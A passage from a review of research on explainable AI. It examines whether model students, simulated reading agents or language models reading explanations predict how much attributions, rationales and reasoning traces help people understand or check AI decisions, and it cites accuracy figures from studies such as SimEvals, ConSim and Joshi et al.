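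Training the student fully before every change to the explainer would take too much computation, so the student takes a single training step instead. The method then calculates how a small change in the highlights would have altered the student after that step, adjusts the explainer in the direction that helps, and repeats the cycle.

With 500 training reviews, student accuracy rose from 81.7% without explanations to 91.5% with the learned highlights. Weighting all the heads equally, the explainer's starting point, gave 83.0%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right heads. The advantage over simpler explanations shrank with more data. With 2,000 reviews, the learned highlights reached 92.8%, but the average of the heads in the last layer reached 91.5% without such training. Gains on image classification were also smaller, from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 images and from 85.2% to 86.0%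 with 9,000.

The study's human checks covered only the plausibility of the highlights, and nobody had to predict the teacher after seeing them. For film reviews, Fernandes and colleagues measured how well the highlights matched words that human annotators had marked. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random highlights would score about 0.5. The learned highlights scored 0.73, equal weighting 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53. For images, the learned highlights came first when three volunteers whom the authors knew ranked four unlabelled explanations by how closely each matched the way they would explain the decision themselves.

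Fernandes and colleagues conclude that student accuracy is a good proxy for plausibility. Their film-review results support this with 1,000 training reviews but not with 500. With 1,000, ranking the six explainers by student accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by overlap with human highlights for 14 of 15 pairs. With 500, the two rankings match for only 9 pairs, and the least plausible explainer trains the second-best student.

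### What people gained in other early studies

Even a dependable link to plausibility would not show that people learn anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected both ratings and accuracy, and found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. On the text task, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. LIME had the highest average rating for text and improved accuracy by about 1 point.

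The experiment covered five explanation methods and two kinds of data, census records and sentences from film reviews. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the teacher's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In a second task, they saw a case with the teacher's output and predicted the teacher's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The team balanced the cases so that guessing the true label wouldn't help.

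Taking both tasks together, the changes in accuracy on text ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, with margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. Like Pruthi and colleagues' study, this one could not have detected a gain of 2 points. The only clear improvement was 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8, from LIME on census records. But with ten combinations of method and data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant even if no explanation worked. Participants also saw every test case twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

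In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used a task that did not tempt participants to answer from their own opinion. The teacher, a BERT model, distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 89.8% accuracy, while people are right only about 60% of the time. The study recruited 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group. Participants could edit a review and see how the teacher's prediction and confidence changed, as well as the highlights if their group had them. By the end, each had seen the teacher's predictions for about 225 different texts.

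They still didn't get better at predicting it. Accuracy was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The 95% interval for LIME's effect ran from −5.5 to +5.4 points, so even this study doesn't rule out a gain as small as the BERT students'.

For a second measure, participants had to reword a review so that the teacher became less confident in its verdict, without changing what the review said about the stay. LIME and integrated gradients gave no lasting advantage, but information taken from a model student did help. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 further hotel reviews. They then showed participants the 20 words that this model associated most strongly with each verdict, and highlighted the words of each review according to the linear model's weights.

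| Result for the BERT teacher | No explanation | Word lists and highlights from the linear student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the teacher | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Verdicts changed by editing, explanations removed | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| Average fall in confidence, explanations removed | 9.2 points | 23.6 points |

The participants had learned something about the teacher that forward simulation did not detect. This makes sense if knowing a few influential words is enough to push a verdict in one direction but not enough to work out the combined effect of all the words in a new review. People can therefore learn from explanations even when forward simulation shows no effect, and scoring a stand-in only on forward simulation could miss explanations that are useful for other tasks.

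The explanation in this experiment came from the linear student, which didn't stand in for the person receiving it, so the student's success doesn't validate using students to score explanations. Arora and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the student-based metric, wrote that they knew of no automated metric that had been shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality.

### Later studies of model and human learners

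Several later studies kept the teaching experiment but used only models as learners. In *ConSim* (2025), whose design Poché and colleagues later reused, the learner is a language model, although the paper notes that a person usually fills this role. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), by Hong and Roth, compares a reading agent with a student trained as in Pruthi and colleagues' work. When attributions were turned into sentences with a fixed template, the agent's gains and the student's gains had weak or even negative rank correlations. If gains in trained students don't reliably predict gains in another model, there is less reason to assume that they predict gains in people.

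The closest thing to a later study that taught both models and people comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that human players don't use but AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, does. They represented each candidate idea as a direction in the program's internal activity and collected positions that exemplified it. They then trained a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, on the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less. This test of teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a test of novelty removed about a quarter of the rest.

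Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and attempted new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Together, their percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 after.

This shows that people can perform better after seeing ideas selected with a model student, but not that the student's progress predicted their improvement. The grandmasters saw only ideas that had passed the filter, and they had no control condition equivalent to the student's random positions. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues caution that teaching another AI system may be inherently different from teaching people. A direct test would teach grandmasters both ideas the student learned well and ideas it failed to learn, without telling them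 which were which, and compare their progress on the two sets.

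## Can a model that reads explanations show which ones will help people?

A trained student gets no explanations during the test, but people using an AI system often have one in front of them. Chen and colleagues' method, SimEvals, copies that situation by giving its reading agent the same material as a human participant, including the explanation. When one explanation helped the agent far more than another, it also helped people more. But the agent's scores did not show how well people would do, and they did not reliably rank explanations with similar scores.

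### How a simulated evaluation works

The researcher first chooses a dataset, a type of teacher to explain, and a rule that determines the right answer to each question. The evaluation then has three steps.

1. Build the observations. Each one contains everything a participant would see for one question, together with the right answer.
2. Train an agent, usually a small neural network, to predict the answer from the observation. This corresponds to the practice round in a human study.
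3. Test the agent on new observations, which still include explanations. Then repeat the process with a fresh agent for each type of explanation and compare the scores.

One of the three tasks was counterfactual. It was to predict whether the teacher's output would rise if a particular feature increased. For participants, the task was about furniture prices. They saw an item's height, its length and the teacher's price for it, and had to say whether a longer item would cost more. When an explanation was given, they also saw an importance score for each measurement. For example, an item priced at $28 might have a height of 112 with a score of −8.3 and a length of 118 with a score of 6.3.

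If every question had concerned the same teacher, the agent could have memorised the lengths at which prices rise and ignored the explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained 10,000 teachers, each on prices from its own saddle-shaped function:

$$y = 30 \pm \big[(x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - b)^2\big]$$

Here $x_1$ is height, $x_2$ is length, and $a$, $b$ and the sign are random. With a plus sign, the price rises with length up to $b$ and then falls, and with a minus sign it does the opposite. A reader can learn little about which case applies from the measurements and the price, so most of the answer has to come from the explanation.

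The sign of the length score in LIME's linear model shows which way the price would move if the item were longer. SHAP, another attribution method, splits the teacher's output into a contribution from each feature. A positive SHAP score for length means that the item's present length adds to its price, but the price could still fall if the item were longer.

### Large gaps carried over to people

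The other two tasks, forward simulation and the data-bug task, used census records and a teacher that predicted people's income. In the data-bug task, the error to detect was that some high earners in the teacher's training data had their real ages replaced by the average, 38. A single record can't reveal this, so each question covered 1,000 records and their explanations, which participants saw as scatter plots.

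Chen and colleagues ran their own human studies for the counterfactual and data-bug tasks, with 20 crowdworkers in each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. For forward simulation, they used the human results from Hase and Bansal's experiment.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People | Proxy gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
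| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% | – | – |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% | +11.3 | +11.2 |
| Counterfactual | None | 60.3% | 48.6% | – | – |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | +3.2 | −2.9 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | +39.4 | +20.8 |
| Data bug | Teacher's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | +8.6 | +7.3 |
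| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% | +32.7 | +23.7 |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | +32.7 | +26.7 |

(Anchors gives a rule: a set of conditions on the features that is enough to fix the teacher's output. A GAM, or generalised additive model, is a teacher simple enough for its own terms to serve as the explanation. In the first two tasks, the agent figures come from training on 1,000 examples.)

The agent scored 12 to 36 points higher than people in every condition, so its accuracy doesn't predict theirs. Its ranking of the explanations is a much better predictor. Within the three tasks, the agent's scores differed by 5 points or more for 11 pairs of conditions, and people's scores had the same order in all 11. Eight of those differences were statistically significant in people. For three more pairs, all in the counterfactual task, the agent's scores differed by less than 5 points, and people's scores had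 the opposite order. For instance, SHAP helped the agent slightly, but people who saw it did no better than people without an explanation.

An agent trained on 16 examples, about as many as people practised on, ranked all four counterfactual conditions in the same order as people did. This was probably luck, because agents trained on 4 or 64 examples did not reproduce that order. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between agent scores, and warn that small differences may not carry over to people.

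The agent also predicts the sizes of the human gains well. Across the eight explanations, the proxy gain differs from the human gain by 6.6 points on average, while predicting no effect would miss by 13.1. Based on how much participants' scores varied, a second human study of the same size would miss by about 5.6. However, the eight gains share only three baselines, and the largest error, nearly 19 points, is for LIME in the counterfactual task, where the choice of explanation affected the agent's results most.

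The almost perfect match in forward simulation deserves less weight because the human figures pool Hase and Bansal's two tasks, and in forward simulation only the agent had explanations for the test cases. The LIME explanation also included the linear model's prediction of the teacher's output, which leaks the label if the reader has it during the test. When the agent received only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%. With only those weights and 100 training examples or fewer, it did worse with LIME than with Anchors.

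People's scores with LIME in the counterfactual task also varied far more than in the other conditions, with a standard deviation of 28 points compared with 13 to 16. Suppose 8 of the 20 participants worked out that the sign of the length score gives the answer and got everything right, while the other 12 did as well as people without an explanation. The average would be 69% and the standard deviation 27 points, almost exactly the observed values. If so, the human gain depends on how many people discover the rule, and the agent's score of 99.7% shows only that the rule exists.

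### Why the information is necessary but not sufficient

This explains much of why reading agents have a better record than trained students. A reading agent measures whether the material in front of the reader contains the answer, which is closer to the human task than measuring what a student's weights absorb in training.

Let $Z$ be everything the reader sees and $U$ the right answer. The best average accuracy that anyone could reach from $Z$ alone is

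$$A^*(Z) = \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_u P(U = u \mid Z)\Big].$$

A well-trained agent comes close to this limit. If the limit is about 65%, as it appears to be for SHAP in the counterfactual task, people can't average 90%, however clear the explanation looks. If the limit is near 100%, people could score anywhere from chance up to that limit. A low score from a well-trained agent is therefore a reason to drop an explanation, while a high score only makes it worth testing with people.

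The limit applies to people only if they bring no useful knowledge of their own. The furniture task came close to meeting this condition, because the prices were artificial and participants were instructed to ignore what they knew about furniture. With photographs or ordinary text, people may know much that a small network does not, so they could do well with explanations that were useless to the agent.

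The agent also has to be a capable learner. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with LightGBM, a decision-tree method, the agent scored 48% in all four counterfactual conditions after 16 examples, which suggests that it was giving the same answer every time. After 64 examples, it reached 99.6% with LIME. A researcher who had trained this agent on only 15 examples, to match the 15 practice questions people received, would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

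A low proxy gain is a weaker reason to reject an explanation than low accuracy is. In forward simulation with a single teacher, the output depends entirely on the record, so a strong enough agent could learn to predict it without explanations. The proxy gain would then be zero, but an explanation might still help people who can't work out the pattern from raw records.

The pilot studies show that people may struggle to use information even when it is present. Participants had trouble with the counterfactual task when items had three or more features, so the team cut the number to two. When the instructions defined the importance scores more fully, several participants believed they had been told a strategy, and many answered that the price would rise whenever the length score was positive. This rule works for LIME but is unreliable for SHAP. The team shortened the definition so that people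 would learn from the feedback instead. The agreement in the table therefore comes from studies that the team had already adjusted to suit people, and the agent's scores would not have revealed either problem. Chen and colleagues suggest discounting an agent's accuracy when an explanation is complex.

It also helped that the differences were large. Twenty people per condition are enough to detect a gain of 20 points or more, whereas the best highlights in Pruthi and colleagues' work improved the stronger students by about 2 points. SimEvals has distinguished explanations that contain the answer from ones that mostly don't, but nobody has shown that it can choose between two good explanations. The data-bug task couldn't test this, because SHAP and GAM both scored 100%.

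The agent is already useful for deciding what to test on people, which is the only use proposed for it. With SHAP, its accuracy on the data-bug task was 63% when each question covered one record, 84% with ten and essentially 100% with a hundred or more, so the team knew that participants would need to see many records at once. The agent can also rule out whole types of explanation. In a test with a dog-breed classifier, it had to detect mislabelled training images. It was right more than 95% of the time when it saw the classifier's prediction and 50 to 65% of the time when it saw heat maps of the important pixels. Participants in an earlier human study of the same problem had also relied on the prediction rather than the heat maps.

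### Language models as readers

A SimEvals agent starts untrained and needs labelled examples of the task. A language model can instead read the instructions of a human study and act as a participant. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tried this with seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini.

They repeated an experiment that Celar and Byrne (2023) ran with 177 people in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. Participants learned about an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving or, in an unfamiliar version, whether a chemical is safe to handle. They read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. Some participants read causal explanations (Elliot was under the limit because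 he drank on a full stomach) and others read counterfactual ones (he would have been over it on an empty stomach). Everyone then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence.

People predicted 66% of the decisions correctly in the familiar domain and 56% in the unfamiliar one. The type of explanation did not detectably affect accuracy (p = 0.71), although people rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful.

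For each of the three measures, the analysis tested the effects of domain and explanation type and whether they interacted, giving nine results. The two best language models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2 72B, matched six. The models did best on accuracy, where Qwen 2 72B matched all three results, and worst on confidence.

Six matches out of nine is only one more than simulated participants who showed no effects would have achieved, because five of the nine human results were not significant. For accuracy, the only effect to reproduce was that people did better in the familiar domain. The experiment did not find that any explanation worked better than the others, so it could not test whether the models can identify the better one. It also had no group without explanations, so it could not test whether the models can predict how much explanations help people.

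Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated only the first of Celar and Byrne's experiments. The second would have been a harder test. In that experiment, 173 people decided for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical, and their decisions were more accurate after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. The effect was small and inconsistent. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the right answer was "safe", and causal ones helped more when it was "not safe". The two types carried almost the same content in different words, so an agent that measures only what information is present would probably score them about equally and miss the difference in people's accuracy. A language model might be sensitive to the wording.

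Their results also depended on choices that have no obvious right answer. Models tended to match people better when the prompt included the earlier conversation. Averaging several runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and never made it worse, but a real participant's answer is not an average of several attempts. The smaller Llama 3 model matched more of the human results than the larger one. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues add that the models may have seen the original study in training.

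### Rankings that no one has checked with people

*ConSim* cites this work as showing "high correlations with human performance", which is generous given that only six of the nine significance results matched. It then uses language models to rank concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal activity through concepts. Each concept is represented by the words that activate it most. One concept for a classifier of biographies might appear as "dentistry", "teeth" and "board-certified".

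The language model reads a description of the task, the important concepts for each class and, in some versions, examples with explanations. It gets no explanations for the texts it is tested on. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o mini cost about $7. A method called non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first with GPT-4o mini and with two Gemini models, and the three models' rankings were similar overall.

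No people took part, and *ConSim* acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking. Agreement between language models doesn't prove it either, since the models may share habits. When the prompt used the real class names, explanations made no clear difference, apparently because GPT-4o mini classified the texts itself. *ConSim* therefore also tested anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the model had to learn the label's meaning from the prompt.

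In their follow-up study, Poché and colleagues tested whether this solved the problem by adding a mock method whose concepts were just the class names. The mock method reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it scored highest of all the methods when labels were anonymous, because readers could learn from it that Class_0 meant surgeon. An explanation like this would presumably help people too. The test therefore rewards information that readers need only because the experimenter hid the class names. A human study with the same design could confirm the language models' ranking and still favour a worthless explanation.

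### When a reading agent and a trained student disagree

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the June 2026 comparison of a reading agent with a trained student, used three language models as teachers and had them answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Again, no people took part. The reading agent, GPT-5-mini, saw a question and the teacher's answer, then predicted the teacher's answer to another question about the same passage. The student was a smaller model that trained on the teacher's answers, with or without explanations. These are the gains in exactly matching answers when the teacher was Llama-3-8B:

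| Explanation | Reading agent | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | +24.0 | +15.3 |
| Most important sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Most important sentence and word, in a fixed template | +8.9 | −1.0 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| Most important word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −0.8 |

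Reasoning traces come first on both measures, but the measures agree on the order of only 3 of the 10 pairs that don't include traces. The template with the most important sentence was the second-best explanation for the agent but did not help the student. Even traces did not always come first for the student, which gained slightly more from rationales written after the answer (4.3 points) than from traces (3.3) when Mistral-7B was the teacher.

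The paper's own rank correlations are narrower in scope, since each covers only one type of explanation. Each compares the two measures across three teachers and two ways of scoring answers, which gives six pairs of numbers. The strong correlation for reasoning traces means that the teachers whose traces helped the agent most also tended to help the student most. With only three teachers, this pattern could easily arise by chance.

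One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two models started with different information. The student read the passage, but the agent's prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't include it. A quoted sentence therefore gave the agent part of a text it had never seen, and even a randomly chosen sentence raised its accuracy by 4.5 points. Much of the agent's gain from reasoning traces also wasn't specific to the teacher that produced them. Llama's traces improved predictions of the other two teachers' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the improvement for Llama's own answers.

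A person who can see the passage probably learns from the quoted sentence only what the teacher relied on, while someone who can't see it may also learn the answer. SimEvals avoids this ambiguity by giving the agent and the participants the same material. An evaluation that uses a language model as the reader needs to do the same before the model's gains can be compared with people's.

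## Do written rationales that help language models help people?

People and language models can read the same written rationale, which should make it easy to compare how much each gains from it. The fullest early comparison is *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023). Joshi, Liu and colleagues measured how often rationales corrected people's answers, used model readers to build a score to predict how often this would happen, and trained a model to write rationales that score higher. The new rationales helped people slightly more often, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

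### How often a rationale corrects an answer

Most of the work used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model-written rationale, and answered again.

Joshi and colleagues called a rationale useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right after people read it, and not useful if the majority answer was wrong after reading. If the majority was right both times, they labelled the rationale "unsure", because people may not have needed it. By this definition, a useful rationale doesn't have to be true. One dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and still led people to the right answer about Capone.

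| Model that wrote the rationales | Its own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | People right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 55.9% |
| T5-Large, trained on the model-reader score | 65.1% | 17.0% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 59.8% |

(The last column is the sum of the useful and unsure shares.)

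Across the three original models, 17.8% of rationales were useful. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the figure was 15.3%. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about rationales written today.

These figures are also hard to interpret on their own. A rationale can't count as useful if people already knew the answer, which lowers the figure. Guessing raises it, because someone who guessed afresh both times on a yes/no question would go from wrong to right a quarter of the time, with or without a rationale. The crowdworkers' first answers agreed only slightly better than chance, so many were probably guessing. No group answered twice without a rationale, so we don't know how often answers would have changed anyway.

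The useful share also leaves out answers that went from right to wrong, so it doesn't measure the net change in people's accuracy. The "not useful" category combines people whom the rationale misled with people who were wrong all along. A set of rationales could be useful 18% of the time and still lower people's accuracy overall.

The comparison between models is more informative because the questions were the same. T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but wrote the least helpful rationales. People who read its rationales got 55.9% of questions right, 11 points lower than T5-Large's own score. People who read GPT-3's rationales got 74.2% right, compared with 60.0% for GPT-3 itself.

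Accuracy was an equally poor guide to individual rationales. Joshi and colleagues measured this with Theil's U,

$$U = \frac{H(X) - H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)},$$

where $X$ is the rationale's category (useful, not useful or unsure), $Y$ is whatever might predict it, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. U is 0 if $Y$ says nothing about $X$, and 1 if it settles the matter. With $Y$ as whether the model had answered the question correctly, U was 0.035, so this knowledge removed only 3.5% of the uncertainty.

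They also had crowdworkers judge the rationales on eight properties, including grammar, factual validity, conciseness and novelty. They report that some of these properties are associated with usefulness, but the evidence is weak. In their statistical model, the estimated effects of even the ten most favourable pairs of properties were smaller than the reported standard deviations. The largest estimate was for the pairing of good grammar with giving away the answer.

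### Predicting usefulness with a model reader

A rationale that teaches something should also help with related questions. GPT-3 wrote the related questions, and crowdworkers checked them. One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and its rationale gives the Kremlin's area as 68 acres and Disneyland's as 85. A related question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Other related questions reword the original or require similar reasoning.

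People who had read the original rationale then answered the related questions:

| Related question | After a useful rationale | After one that was not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 72% | 24% |
| Same facts, opposite answer | 68% | 39% |
| Similar reasoning | 46% | 39% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that success on related questions is a good indicator of usefulness, but much of the pattern follows from their definitions. A rationale is "not useful" if people got the original question wrong after reading it, so they will tend to get a rewording of that question wrong too. Questions with similar reasoning are a better test of whether people learned something they could apply elsewhere. On those questions, the difference was only 7 points, and people did no better than chance even after reading useful rationales.

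The automated score, GEN-U, puts a model in the person's place. It uses two copies of T5-base, a smaller relative of the models that wrote the rationales. One answers each related question without the rationale and the other answers with it, which makes the second a reading agent. Each related question $i$ gets a value:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it} \\ 0 & \text{if both answers are right} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer with the rationale is wrong} \end{cases}$$

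GEN-U is the most common value among the questions related to one rationale, of which there were 5.7 on average.

Its association with human usefulness was 0.227 in Theil's U, compared with 0.035 for the model's own accuracy. Joshi and colleagues still call 0.227 low, and it leaves 77% of the uncertainty unexplained. However, Theil's U is small even for moderately strong relationships. If two yes/no measures each split the cases evenly and agree on 77% of them, U is about 0.23. At 61% agreement, it is about 0.035. A measure with the stronger association could help a researcher compare two large sets of rationales but would often be wrong about a single rationale.

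Some of the association may come from how easy the questions are. The three values of GEN-U correspond to the three human categories, and an easy question will tend to produce a 0 from the model and an "unsure" from people whatever the rationale contains. One could test this by checking whether, among different rationales for the same question, the one with the higher GEN-U helps people more.

### What a two-point improvement is worth

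Joshi and colleagues then used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large. Their method, Quark, labels each generated rationale with its reward and teaches the model to write text that matches the label. They can then prompt the trained model with the highest-reward label.

In new human tests with 458 questions, useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0% (69 to 78), and those that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2% (202 to 184).

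If the two tests are treated as separate samples, the 2-point rise in useful rationales has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +7 points, and the 3.9-point rise in people's accuracy after reading the rationales has an interval of about −2.5 to +10. Both tests used the same questions, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals. The paper reports no significance test. Reliably detecting a rise from 15% to 17% would take about 5,500 questions for each version of the model.

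The measurement was also noisy. Crowdworkers who read the original T5-Large rationales had an agreement of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a different set of five people could easily have produced a different majority. T5-Large's accuracy fell by 2 points, or nine questions, in training. The paper describes this as keeping most of the model's performance, yet counts a rise of nine useful rationales as an improvement.

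The result is therefore weak evidence that a higher GEN-U helps people, and even weaker evidence about what harder training would do, because training barely raised the reward. Average GEN-U rose from −0.315 to −0.26, equivalent to about 25 of the 458 rationales moving up one step. Using GPT-3's rationales instead of T5-Large's would have raised people's accuracy by 18 points, nearly five times as much as the training did.

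### Traces that train models well and read badly

T5-Large and GPT-3 gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Newer models write reasoning traces that can be thousands of words long, and developers often use these to train smaller models. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that work best for training are also the clearest to people.

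Their questions came with a list of dated facts about a person. One asks which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The study compared four kinds of text:

- The full trace from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. For Collard, it goes through his positions one by one, compares their dates, and dismisses an entry that has him as an Anglican bishop.
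- A summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o mini in under 100 words.
- An explanation of R1's answer, written afterwards.
- A correct trace generated by a fixed rule, which names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact.

Four small Llama and Qwen models were trained on each kind of reasoning trace. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the rule-generated traces generally gave the lowest. Separately, 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, read five examples and rated them on a five-point scale.

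| Text | "I could follow each step" | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 | 2.39 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Rule-generated correct trace | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.86 |

People rated R1's traces as the hardest to follow and the rule-generated ones as the clearest, though summaries and explanations took less effort. The differences between R1's traces and the rule-generated ones were statistically significant on every dimension. A companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), reports the same human study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

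A likely reason for the split is that people already know how to compare two sets of dates. A page of comparisons only gives them more to read, whereas a small model may need to practise writing the comparisons out before it can make them reliably. The study's evidence isn't enough to confirm this, because R1's traces differ from the others in length, style and content all at once.

The poor training value of the clear traces may also be specific to these questions. Compared with training on answers alone, training on the rule-generated traces lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 52.9% in one Qwen model and from 44.7% to 39.6% in one Llama model. On a set of real search queries, traces built in a similar way raised the same Qwen model's accuracy from 3.4% to 26.3% and left the Llama model's almost unchanged. The human study covered only the questions about dates.

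The most important limitation is that participants saw the model's answer and rated the text that came with it, rather than solving problems themselves. The results show that the text most useful for training a model isn't necessarily the text people find clearest, but they don't show that people would answer more questions correctly with the clearer text.

The same limit applies to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method meant to keep published reasoning traces readable to people but useless to competitors for training. The method removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. In most comparisons across 31 questionnaires, respondents judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But a 32-billion-parameter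 student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on a mathematics competition instead of 54.2%, a loss of about two problems out of 30.

The order of the steps in a trace affects how well a student model learns from it, because the model has to produce the trace one word at a time. If the conclusion comes first, the model has to state the result before working it out. A person reading the trace can take the conclusion on trust and then check the steps, as with a lemma and its proof. A trained student's score therefore partly measures how easy the trace is to imitate, and people can read a trace without having to imitate it.

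### How accurate people are after reading a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to the missing measurement by showing people similar kinds of text and scoring their decisions. High-school graduates judged whether R1's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Each person judged eight answers, four of them correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

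| Shown with R1's answer | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1 trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

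People rated the full traces helpful least often, in line with the low ratings in the earlier study, but were at least as accurate with them as with anything else. Their accuracy rose 6.6 points with a trace and 2.4 points with a summary. With about 200 judgements per condition, though, each gain has a standard error of around 5 points, so the study can't establish that any of these texts helped or that one was better than another.

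Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures for full traces don't fit that conclusion well, because people accepted more right answers with a trace but no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% when people saw that argument, although this difference is also within the noise.

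Within the group that saw full traces, people judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't call the trace helpful. People rated each trace after judging the answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how they felt about an answer they had already accepted or rejected.

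*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found that a reasoning format designed for people improved their ratings of the system but not their accuracy in checking its answers. The format divides a reasoning trace into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, its premises and an intermediate result, and readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. Eighty people checked answers to school mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People with the structured traces rated the system easier to use and more useful. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people with ordinary traces, but that difference was not significant (95% interval about −17 to +5 points).

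The same format raised a small model's own accuracy on such problems from 36.7% to 48.7%. This is only indirect evidence that a text can help models without helping people, because the small model gained from writing in the format, while people read traces by a 70-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy the format hardly changed (95.3% to 95.9%). Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit for people, since the structured traces were about three times as long.

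None of these studies gave the same traces to people and to a model reader and scored both. A test described in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) would suit that comparison. The reader sees a reasoning text with one step marked and picks which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change the marked step. Exactly one choice is correct, so guessing gives 25%, and the question means the same thing for a person and a model.

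### Traces that don't transfer between models

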